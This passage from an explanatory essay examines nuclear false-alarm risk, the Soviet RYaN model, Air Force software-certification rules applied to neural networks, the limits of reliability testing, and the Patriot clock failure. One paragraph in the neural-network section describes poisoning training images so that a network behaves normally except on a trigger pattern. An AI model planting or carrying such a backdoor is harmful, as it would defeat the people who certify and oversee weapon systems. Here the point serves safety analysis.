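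| Case | *f* | *r* | *d* | Mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 years |
| Riding out attacks | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 years |
| Launch on warning, better software | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Launch on warning, better software that people trust too much | 0.2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 years |

Changing the doctrine makes a mistaken launch 500 times less likely, with the same computers and officers. To get the same improvement from software while keeping launch on warning, engineers would have to reduce false alarms from two a year to one every 250 years.

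The formula also gives the false alarm rate that a government can accept. If it would tolerate one mistaken launch in a million years, then with these values for *r* and *d*, a country that launches on warning could allow one false alarm in 5,000 years, and a country that rides out attacks could allow one in ten years. A warning system could therefore be reliable enough for the second country but not for the first.

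In reality the three factors affect one another. Launch on warning leaves less time for checking, which should raise *r* as well as *d*, so doctrine probably has a larger effect than the table shows.

A defender of launch on warning would object that this counts only one kind of mistake. A country that waits might lose its silo missiles, and an enemy who expects it to wait might be more willing to attack. The size of the risk from waiting is hard to establish. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticised a Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, for assuming the threat of a surprise attack without proving it and for not weighing that threat against the added risk of a mistaken launch.

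With the illustrative numbers, a one-in-a-million daily chance of attack is about 0.04 percent a year, while the first row of the table implies one mistaken launch in a hundred years, which is about 27 times as frequent. A defender of launch on warning can answer that attacks are so unlikely partly because the missiles could be launched before they were hit. If abandoning the policy made an attack much more likely, the advantage of abandoning it would shrink or disappear. Better software would not settle this disagreement about how enemies behave.

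### RYaN

Estimating the chance of an attack before any sensor reports one is a political judgement. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer model in the mid-1970s to support that judgement and had it running before the end of the decade. The model was called RYaN, which the National Security Archive explains as a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called it VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise".

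Military and economic specialists built the model on a database of over 40,000 weighted elements. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped* quotes this figure from the Board's report. The elements reportedly represented military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

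The program combined all this into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The experts considered the country safe from an American first strike at 60, but wanted 70 to leave a margin. They would consider it dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45.

RYaN therefore measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. Its users assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The strength score itself may have been reasonable. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their plans required. The weak point was the assumption that superiority might lead to an attack, which was a matter of validation rather than correct arithmetic. Nobody could check that assumption against experience, since no country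 had ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack.

From 1981 the name also covered a worldwide search for signs of an attack. KGB officers abroad had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses as well as military bases. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. Officers in London doubted that an attack was coming but sent what they could find. They took one report, on a cruise missile exercise, from a British newspaper, and it arrived in Moscow marked "of strategic importance". When they reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The Board described a cycle in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which worried them further.

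By Bayes' rule, a sign is evidence of an attack only if it is more common before attacks than at other times. Blood drives and military exercises also happen in peacetime, and an indicator that detects preparations for nuclear war will probably also detect a realistic rehearsal for one. In November 1983, NATO's exercise Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, some of its features matched official Soviet indicators, including new release procedures and slips of the tongue that referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes". Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

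It is unclear how close RYaN came to causing a war. The Board found no sign that the model was part of any operational plan, and could not say how much it influenced the leadership, though a partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. Business Insider's headline that the program helped the Soviet Union "decide when to launch a nuclear war" goes further than this evidence. American intelligence agencies dismissed the scare as propaganda in 1984. Historians still argue about it, though the National Security Archive considers the Board's report the best evidence that the danger was real.

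The Board attributed the danger mainly to doctrine. According to Soviet military writings, the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. Under such a doctrine, the Board wrote, "strong misperceptions could easily precipitate a strong, ill-founded reaction". Pre-emption is worse in this respect than launch on warning, because a country that strikes first acts on a forecast that no sensor can show to be wrong. Under launch on warning, the country waits for missiles to appear, so its officers can compare satellite and radar data.

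### AI and the forces behind it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command and control without considering a country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and strategic priorities. If a country gave up its silo missiles, it would have no need to launch them on warning, and a mistaken warning would be less dangerous whether or not an AI had produced it. Lin does not say whether the United States should give up its silo missiles.

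The calculation above supports him, because *f* and *d* multiply. An AI that doubles the number of false alarms doubles a risk that may be tiny in one country and intolerable in another. But removing the silos would not remove all the pressure to decide quickly. Soviet leaders also feared for their own lives. Only they could release the codes that unlocked the missiles, and the Board judged that without their orders the arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless". A country whose leaders could die in the first few minutes of an attack has a reason to decide quickly even if its weapons are safe at sea.

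One reply to Lin's concern is that AI could improve the warnings, and he accepts that it might resolve conflicting signals faster. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings from a failing sensor.

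Such tools might have helped with some past alarms. A classifier might have recognised the falling rocket body of October 1979, and a comparison of signatures might have shown that reflected sunlight caused Petrov's alarm. Both might still have missed the November 1979 simulation. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the AI may lack.

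Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, is more pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He accepts that better early warning could be stabilising but expects the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the benefits. He shares Lin's worry about false confidence, especially under time pressure, when people tend to trust machines too much. In the last row of the table, for example, the software gives a tenth as many false alarms, but people are ten times as likely to believe one, so the overall risk does not change.

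Lin and Shanahan fear that an enemy could use AI to find submarines, which are now the safest place for a country's missiles. A country that lost confidence in its submarines would have more reason to launch on warning, even if its own warning computers contained no AI.

The extra time that better technology provides may not last. The Soviet Union gained about 17 minutes of warning time from its new radars and satellites, then believed a single NATO deployment had cut it by 22 minutes. An AI that checked a warning two minutes faster would help only if leaders used the two minutes to think. They might instead shorten the procedure, or their opponents might deploy faster weapons.

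Because the risk from software and doctrine is a product of the two, it can't be naturally divided into a share for each. Responsibility is easier to assign. The people who built and bought NORAD's computers were responsible for letting test data reach a live display, whatever the president planned to do about a warning, but they did not choose the doctrine. A government that keeps the option of launching on warning has a duty to demand an extremely low false alarm rate. If engineers cannot show that any system achieves that rate, the government's choice is more at fault than the software.

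Demanding fewer false alarms from an AI than NORAD's computers produced in 1980 would be a double standard only if the two systems served similar forces and plans.

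## The rules for software that can arm or launch a nuclear weapon

The software that arms and releases American nuclear weapons has to meet much stricter rules than NORAD's warning computers, which could not launch anything. The Air Force sets out its rules in *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual also known as DAFMAN 91-119 and last changed in August 2022. It may be the strictest software safety standard that any government has published.

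The manual never mentions AI, machine learning or neural networks, and the U.S. Air Force was certifying nuclear software long before the current interest in AI. Its *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* covered such software in 1994. If a neural network fails these rules, it is probably not because they were written to be harder on AI.

### From a human decision to the weapon

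The manual rests on four Defense Department standards for nuclear "surety", a term that covers safety, security and control. They demand "positive measures" to:

- stop a weapon from producing a nuclear yield (a yield equivalent to four pounds of TNT) if it is in an accident or its crew jettisons it;
- prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without war orders or direction from a competent authority;
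- prevent the same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
- keep the weapons adequately secure.

The manual applies these standards through "critical signals", which are actions or messages that help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. On a bomber, for example, the crew enters a code that authorises the use of the weapon and gives a reversible consent to "prearm" it. Later signals release the weapon from the aircraft and arm it. On a ground-based missile, the signal that starts the rocket motors takes the place of the release signal. Checks of the target's location before the fuze can work also count as critical signals. So does the "safing command", which puts the weapon into a state in which even a launch or release would not cause a nuclear explosion.

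Every signal that moves a weapon towards detonation has to begin with a deliberate act by an authorised person. The office that manages the weapon system must trace each critical signal from that act to the function it activates on the weapon. It must list every component along the path, what each could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from that component. A component counts as "nuclear critical" if it can interpret the signal or alter it harmfully. A device that converts an encrypted signal from one digital format to another does not count, because it cannot read the signal and so cannot change it in any meaningful way.

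Under these rules, software that loses a crew's launch order makes the weapon unreliable but not unsafe, while software that loses a cancellation causes a safety failure. A single human action must therefore be enough to cancel, but the software may issue the final signal to launch or release only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. Safing commands take priority over all other messages. In case the main computer crashes, the manual suggests a small separate device that monitors a regular "keep alive" message and switches off all critical functions if the message stops.

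In memory and in transit, software must also represent a critical signal with a bit pattern that a two-bit error cannot turn into another valid pattern. NORAD's 1980 message format was far weaker, since in the usual binary codes for digits, changing a single bit turns a zero into a two.

### Three grades of verification

A branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides how much checking each component needs. The highest grade, nuclear safety cross-check analysis, applies to software that starts, validates or could harmfully alter a critical signal, and to anything that shares unprotected memory with such software.

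The checkers must be independent of the developers in management, money and technical work. Checkers and developers cannot belong to the same company, and if both are government bodies, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency. The development team may not take on a former checker for at least three years, or for the length of the last release cycle if that was longer. The checkers must assemble their own set of tools, mostly from the original suppliers. As a last step, they should build the program from its source code themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered.

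In cross-check analysis, the checkers look for sabotage as well as honest mistakes, whereas most reviewers assume that programmers' mistakes are honest. The checkers must write their own procedures for finding sabotage. They must also show that the system performs its authorised functions when it has authorisation, "and nothing else". Showing that the software does nothing else is much harder than showing that it works, because no specification can list everything that a program should not do.

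The checkers must not share their methods, plans or test configurations with the developer. The developer still receives reports of defects, which should not reveal how the checkers found them, and must address any that affect safety. If a defect looks like sabotage, the report must go directly to the Safety Center. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to write defective software that passes them. Machine-learning engineers keep test data out of training for a similar reason.

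The middle grade, nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation, has the same rules on independence and secrecy, but its checkers assume that any defects are unintentional. It covers software that carries targeting data within the aircraft or missile, much navigation software, and programs that simulate a weapon. It also covers some test equipment, such as a tester that could wrongly pass a damaged part needed to make the weapon safe. The checkers may use the developer's test procedures but may not give the developer improved versions.

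Regression testing, the lowest grade, means repeating earlier tests after a change. The developer can do it without an independent checker. It applies when a change to other code could indirectly affect the nuclear critical code, but the Safety Center has judged this unlikely. The developer must rerun every test showing that critical signals work only with authorisation and that safing commands always work. The final tests must run on hardware equivalent to the real system, whereas NORAD did much of its testing on the live warning computers.

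These rules are mainly strict about evidence and independence. A U.S. Air Force verification report must name the person who carried out each procedure, whereas AECL's quality assurance manager could not name the two experts who had supposedly reviewed the Therac-25's code. The manual sets no failure rate for software, but developers must define the maximum acceptable rates for certain faults that affect critical signals. An Air Force instruction places the service's numerical requirements in a companion manual.

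### Testing a neural network against the text

A neural network is a machine-learning program that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each similar to the braking formula given earlier. Suppose engineers want one to confirm a target's location, before a weapon's fuze can work, by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map. They train it in advance, fix its parameters and run it with a program written in C. The network would need a cross-check analysis because it would validate a critical signal. The rules would cover its parameters even if the developer called them data, because the manual counts data files and external parameters as software.

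The table compares this small network with a frontier AI model that runs on ordinary servers and receives the same pictures. The verdicts are inferences from the text, but in practice the Safety Center decides which requirements apply.

| Rule | Small fixed network | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, C or C++ only, with no compiling during use | Can pass | Fails as companies usually run such models |
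| No changes to its own instructions | Passes | Fails if it can rewrite its own program |
| Deterministic execution | Can pass | Fails if it chooses its words at random |
| Single-purpose components for starting or passing on critical signals | Passes | Fails |
| No general-purpose computers where they could affect critical signals | Passes on a dedicated processor | Fails |
| Full review of the source code of any commercial or open-source software | Passes if the developer wrote it all | Fails if the company keeps the code secret |
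| No unused code | Passes, but the test shows little | Can pass, but the test shows little |
| Source code "intelligible and easily audited" | Doubtful | Doubtful at best |
| Authorised functions "and nothing else" | Fails unless checkers can test every input | Fails |

The small network meets most of the coding rules because they apply to the program that runs it, which is short and ordinary. It should also meet the bans on global variables, uninitialized variables and allocating more memory during operation. The problem is the parameters, which rules written for conventional code often don't cover.

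The preferred check for unused code, for example, is to run the software and record whether each statement executes at least once. In conventional software, this shows which rules the tests have exercised. A neural network repeats the same few lines of multiplication and addition for every picture, so a handful of pictures may execute them all. Coverage would then be perfect, but testers would learn almost nothing about how the network treats other pictures.

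A neural network that learned during use would be impossible to certify. The Air Force may field only certified configurations, and a network that had learned something new would no longer match its certified copy. This would hold even if a developer argued that the ban on self-modifying code does not apply because changing a network's parameters does not change its instructions. Nuclear critical software cannot have continuous delivery, the practice of sending frequent updates straight to users after the developer's own tests, for the same reason. Each retrained version of the network would need certification again.

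The demand that source code be "intelligible and easily audited", even if a machine generated it, looks like the clearest obstacle. Training is arguably a way of generating a program automatically, and nobody can read the program's purpose from thousands or millions of numbers. A developer could reply that the source code is the short program in C and that the parameters are a data file. This reply has some merit because the manual never defines source code. The demand is also worded with "should", whereas formal requirements use "shall". But a formal requirement supports it. The program office must give the checkers all the data they need to verify compliance, and the checkers should be able to reach a conclusive answer. A file of parameters would meet this requirement only if the checkers had a way to draw conclusions from it.

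Showing that the network does "nothing else" is harder still. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images in 256 shades of grey has more than 24,000 digits, so checkers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Checkers can't test every input to a large conventional program either, but they can read its branches and pick test values on either side of each threshold. They can't work out a comparable list of inputs to test by reading a network's parameters.

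Very small networks could be an exception. Flash memory wears out, so some systems spread their data around the chip, a technique called wear-levelling. The manual bans wear-levelling for memory that could affect critical signals, because moving the data reduces confidence in the tests, but permits it if the developer tests every possible combination of addresses. The same reasoning might permit a network with two eight-bit inputs, since a checker could test all 65,536 possible input combinations. But the developer could then replace the network with a plain table of the 65,536 answers.

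Sabotage would also be difficult to rule out. Someone who tampers with the training pictures can make a network behave normally except when a particular pattern appears. The manual has no rules about training data, though it requires precautions against a comparable attack through compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine code. Developers must buy compilers anonymously or by some other route that hides their use in nuclear weapons.

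This omission also weakens the bit-for-bit comparison. Training usually starts from random numbers, so checkers who retrained the network would probably get different parameters unless the developer had recorded every random choice and the checkers could repeat the same arithmetic. If they used the developer's parameters and only recompiled the C program, the two copies would match, but the checkers would learn nothing about how the parameters were produced.

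A neural network would have the best chance of meeting these rules in a role where it could only prevent a launch. Navigation information that can block a critical signal but has no part in validating the target does not need the middle grade of verification. If the network blocked a launch by mistake, the weapon would be less reliable but no less safe. The developer would still have to keep the network out of the memory that critical software uses.

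### Deviations and older software

A program office that cannot comply with "any requirement in this manual" can seek a deviation under a separate Air Force instruction, so none of these obstacles is absolute. An approved deviation could allow a network whose parameters nobody can audit, perhaps on the condition that a conventional program limits what the network can do. It presumably could not excuse a breach of the four surety standards, which come from the Defense Department. The manual does not require the Air Force to publish its deviations, so outsiders cannot tell how far the standard applied in practice falls short of the written one.

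If software with an existing nuclear certification cannot feasibly meet current development standards, programmers may modify it under the standard they originally used, such as one the Defense Department issued in 1988. New software does not have this option, whether it is a neural network or a conventional program, so the rule puts AI at a disadvantage only because it is new.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) rewrote the fourth of these standards, which now requires measures against unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". The official Deborah Rosenblum said in the department's press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The new wording takes effect only after the department and the armed services revise their own rules. The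 Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive from January 2026, still lists the Department of Defense's 2014 implementing manual, so the change had probably not reached the Air Force by then.

The Air Force has also been rewriting the software manual. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists from the service, industry and other parts of government met for three days to work on it. They wanted the manual to keep up with emerging technology and give weapons programmes more flexibility. A new edition could therefore address neural networks directly or relax some of the rules that now hinder their use.

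### Software outside the manual

The strict rules cover less software than the manual's title suggests. Aircraft mission-planning software needs no nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. An AI could therefore help plan a nuclear mission and propose its targets without undergoing any of the tests in the table. The operator would still enter the data but might know little about how the AI had chosen it.

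Some commercial software in support facilities is exempt too. One exemption covers software that comes with a commercial component and that users cannot modify without the manufacturer's permission. Another covers products that have been on sale for at least five years, if the facility uses them as their designers intended. A third covers software whose failure could not affect the surety standards. A commercial machine-learning product could in principle qualify for any of these, though the program office would have to document the reason.

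Software from the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy does not need Air Force certification if it runs in the conditions for which that agency approved it. The agencies do their own checks, so these exemptions do not necessarily mean weaker ones. The aims of the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), for example, include preventing accidents and unauthorised use.

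The manual almost certainly doesn't cover attack-warning computers. It applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release or authorise a nuclear weapon, to monitor its use, or to make it safe, and a report of incoming missiles is not used for any of these. The 2026 Department of the Air Force directive defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated equipment, facilities, procedures and people, and does not mention warning. Shanahan places attack warning within the nuclear command-and-control system, and writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems of that kind.

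The Department of Defense's manual *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) refers to a separate directive on safety rules for nuclear command and control, S-5210.81, titled *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Command and Control, Safety, and Security*. The "S" marks the directive as classified. The rules for warning computers may be as strict as those in the manual, but the public cannot check.

Software that exchanges data with nuclear critical software may need regression testing. A warning computer that could start a launch by itself would be nuclear critical, and it would break the rule that critical signals begin with human intent. If people must act on a warning before a weapon can be launched, the manual does not cover the information they rely on. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 all occurred in the part of the chain that supplies this information.

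### Fail-safe reviews that include AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. In September 2026 its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on all countries with nuclear weapons to examine this wider set of systems. The organisation describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of nuclear and related systems, intended to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Its co-chairs, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, also support such reviews. Its *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a country can review its own weapons without negotiating with anyone.

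Isabelle Williams argues in the 2026 article that a promise to keep humans in control is not enough. AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, so it could influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions. If leaders rely on its assessments, or have too little time to question them, it is unclear what human control means. She adds that the people who build frontier AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

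According to Williams, earlier reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test and validate the technology. The criticism about intended behaviour does not really fit the Department of the Air Force manual, whose cross-check analysis is meant to find unintended behaviour. The other two criticisms fit the manual well, because it assumes that an operator's act expresses the operator's own judgement and that checkers with enough data can determine whether software complies.

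Williams gives little evidence that AI is already used in nuclear operations. She infers much of the danger from its use in conventional wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran. Governments keep most details of their nuclear systems secret, so outsiders would struggle to find better evidence. Reviewers with access to those systems could establish which of them use AI and whether anyone has independently checked that AI.

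## Failure-rate targets and what testing can prove

The U.S. Air Force's manual explains how to check nuclear software but sets no overall failure rate for it to meet. Civil industries do set failure rates for their systems, some as low as one failure in a billion hours. Such a target helps only if someone can show that a system meets it, and nobody can show by testing alone that software fails so rarely.

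### How engineers arrived at the numbers

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, tried to infer acceptable risks from the risks that society already ran. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits. He estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from hazards imposed on them. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of a 1980 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, suggests that this view may need revision. A simpler objection to Starr's method is that past death rates show what people put up with, perhaps without knowing the risk, rather than what they would agree to.

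Khlaaf and West quote limits that Starr later proposed for nuclear power. The upper limit was 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths per million people, which he considered similar to the accepted risks of everyday life. Designers were to aim for 10⁻⁸. The quotation gives this target as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. The error is probably in the conversion, since Starr described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which he usually put at around one in a million. He also thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which ones to accept.

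IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment in many industries, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each is a range of tolerable failure rates for a safety function, such as shutting off a boiler when the pressure gets too high.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function is in frequent or continuous use | Chance of failure per use, if the function is rarely needed |
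|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Carmakers use a related scheme with levels A to D. As Lohn explains, the level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Only the worst rating on all three leads to level D, which covers accidental airbag inflation, for example. Automation can raise a function's level because there may be no attentive driver to correct a mistake.

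Engineers cannot predict how often software will fail, so IEC 61508 recommends development methods that become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what those methods prove about a finished system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

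### One failure in a billion flight hours

The most famous target comes from aviation. In its original circular on the subject, *AC 25.1309-1*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classed failures as probable, improbable or extremely improbable, and tied these classes to how badly a failure would affect safety. For a catastrophic failure, "extremely improbable" has come to mean an average of no more than one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

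European guidance explains where the figure came from. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed all systems together one catastrophic failure in ten million hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

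*10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour*

The target applies to one kind of catastrophic system failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to crashes from all causes or to errors in a program. Milder failures are allowed to be much more frequent. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a limit of one in a thousand flight hours for minor failures under European rules for vertical take-off aircraft.

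Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even at a failure rate of one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They thought the target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

A separate standard, DO-178C, covers aircraft software. It has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure to E for software with no effect on safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program brakes only when an obstacle is close and the car is moving fast, they need one test in which both conditions hold, one in which only the first does, and one in which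 only the second does.

DO-178C assigns software no failure probability. In a passage that Lohn quotes, the standard states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". An earlier edition explained more fully that no available method produced numbers regulators could trust. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the official requirement left out software faults. If a risk analysis shows that an aircraft needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, they argued, that rate has to include failures caused by design errors. They concluded that regulators required a very low failure probability and then accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

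Some papers on AI blur this distinction. Lohn lists level A beside 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in a table, though he warns that the table is only a rough guide. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes the target for flight controls as proof that engineers can verify numerical safety thresholds for highly complex systems. Engineers can verify the hardware's share of that target, but for software they verify that the developer did the prescribed work.

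### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *p* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e⁻ᵖᵗ*. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the test has to be long enough that a program with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

*e⁻ᵖᵗ = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p*

Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Demonstrating even the upper limit of SIL 1 takes 34 years, and that of SIL 4 takes 34,000. A single failure during the test raises the required testing time from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. If programmers then fix the mistake, they have a new program and arguably have to start the test again. For functions that are rarely needed, the same rule gives the required number of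 trials instead of hours. SIL 4 requires 30,000 realistic trials without a failure, which may be feasible for a simple shutdown system.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Running many copies of the software at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight were one in a billion, engineers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

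Fixing bugs as they appear would also take too long to reach the aviation target. In one set of experimental data, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that rate of improvement had continued, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.

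The most promising idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. If two versions failed together only once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

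Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or give up on proving reliability by experiment, and that "neither option is very appealing". They found an exception for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing for the aviation target falls to about 1.3 years. The exception does not cover flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

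Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a rational observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing. A stronger conclusion would need other evidence, such as the developer's record, but that record does not add much. If the observer again starts with no opinion and the previous ten projects by the same method all succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is only 11 in 12.

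One solution is to build systems that do not need near-perfect software. Guidelines for British nuclear power did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 uses. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate equipment. This approach relies on a claim about the software that is modest enough for engineers to have some chance of proving it.

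In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had used their argument to defend the aviation standard, reasoning that regulators are right not to ask for a failure rate that nobody can prove. Others objected to any use of probabilities for design errors because they thought it tempted people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation showing how little confidence anyone has in a system is useful to the people deciding whether to use it. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. Faster computers have made huge simulated tests practical, but the results depend on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

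### Parnas and missile defence

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. No one could run such tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme President Reagan announced in 1983 for destroying nuclear missiles in flight. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long advised the US Navy, joined a panel on the programme's computing in 1985 and soon resigned. He explained why in a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

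Parnas argued that large programs become dependable through use, as people run into errors and programmers correct them. But the first real use of this missile-defence software would be during a nuclear attack. Its designers would have to guess how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and the enemy would be trying to make those guesses wrong. The battle would probably destroy some of the computers and communication links, in a pattern no one could predict. It would last perhaps half an hour, too short for anyone to find and correct a mistake. He concluded that even if the software happened to be good enough, nobody would have grounds to trust it, so the United States could not give up its own missiles and rely on the defence.

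The programme's advisers answered later that year in the Eastport Study Group's report. They agreed that a tightly centralised system would be unmanageable and proposed battle stations that would work largely on their own. Engineers could then test a few stations and infer how hundreds would perform. This design makes the software smaller and easier to check, but Parnas replied that the stations would still have to share data to track missiles and tell warheads from decoys. If they all ran the same program, a systematic failure could also disable them all at once. And testing a few stations would not show how the real enemy would behave.

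Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as evidence that very large, dispersed computer systems can be dependable. Littlewood and Strigini report that Bell's switches met their target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew the switches were dependable from years of operation, and Parnas said missile defence would lack that kind of evidence.

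Other defenders said that the system did not have to be perfect, because an attacker who could not be sure of success would be deterred. This is probably their best reply, but it changes the software's purpose. Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and for that the United States would have to trust the defence itself, not just make an enemy fear that it might work. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed with Parnas in 1988, judging that the software had a significant chance of failing catastrophically in the system's first battle. The United States never built the full system, so its performance could not settle the argument.

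### The Patriot's clock

Another missile defence, the Patriot, did see combat. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. GAO traced the failure to how the software measured time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The 24-bit register cut it off at a value too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had grown to

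*100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds*

According to GAO, this shifted the area where the radar looked for the Scud by 687 metres, and the system found nothing there. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that a consistently slow clock would have done little harm, because the software used the difference between two times and their errors would nearly cancel. But programmers had installed a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the code, so the errors no longer cancelled.

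The designers had expected a mobile Patriot unit to run for only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, Israel reported that accuracy declined after eight hours. The Army warned users about "very long" running times without saying how long that was, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Better software might not have saved the soldiers, because analysts still dispute how often Patriots hit their targets in that war.

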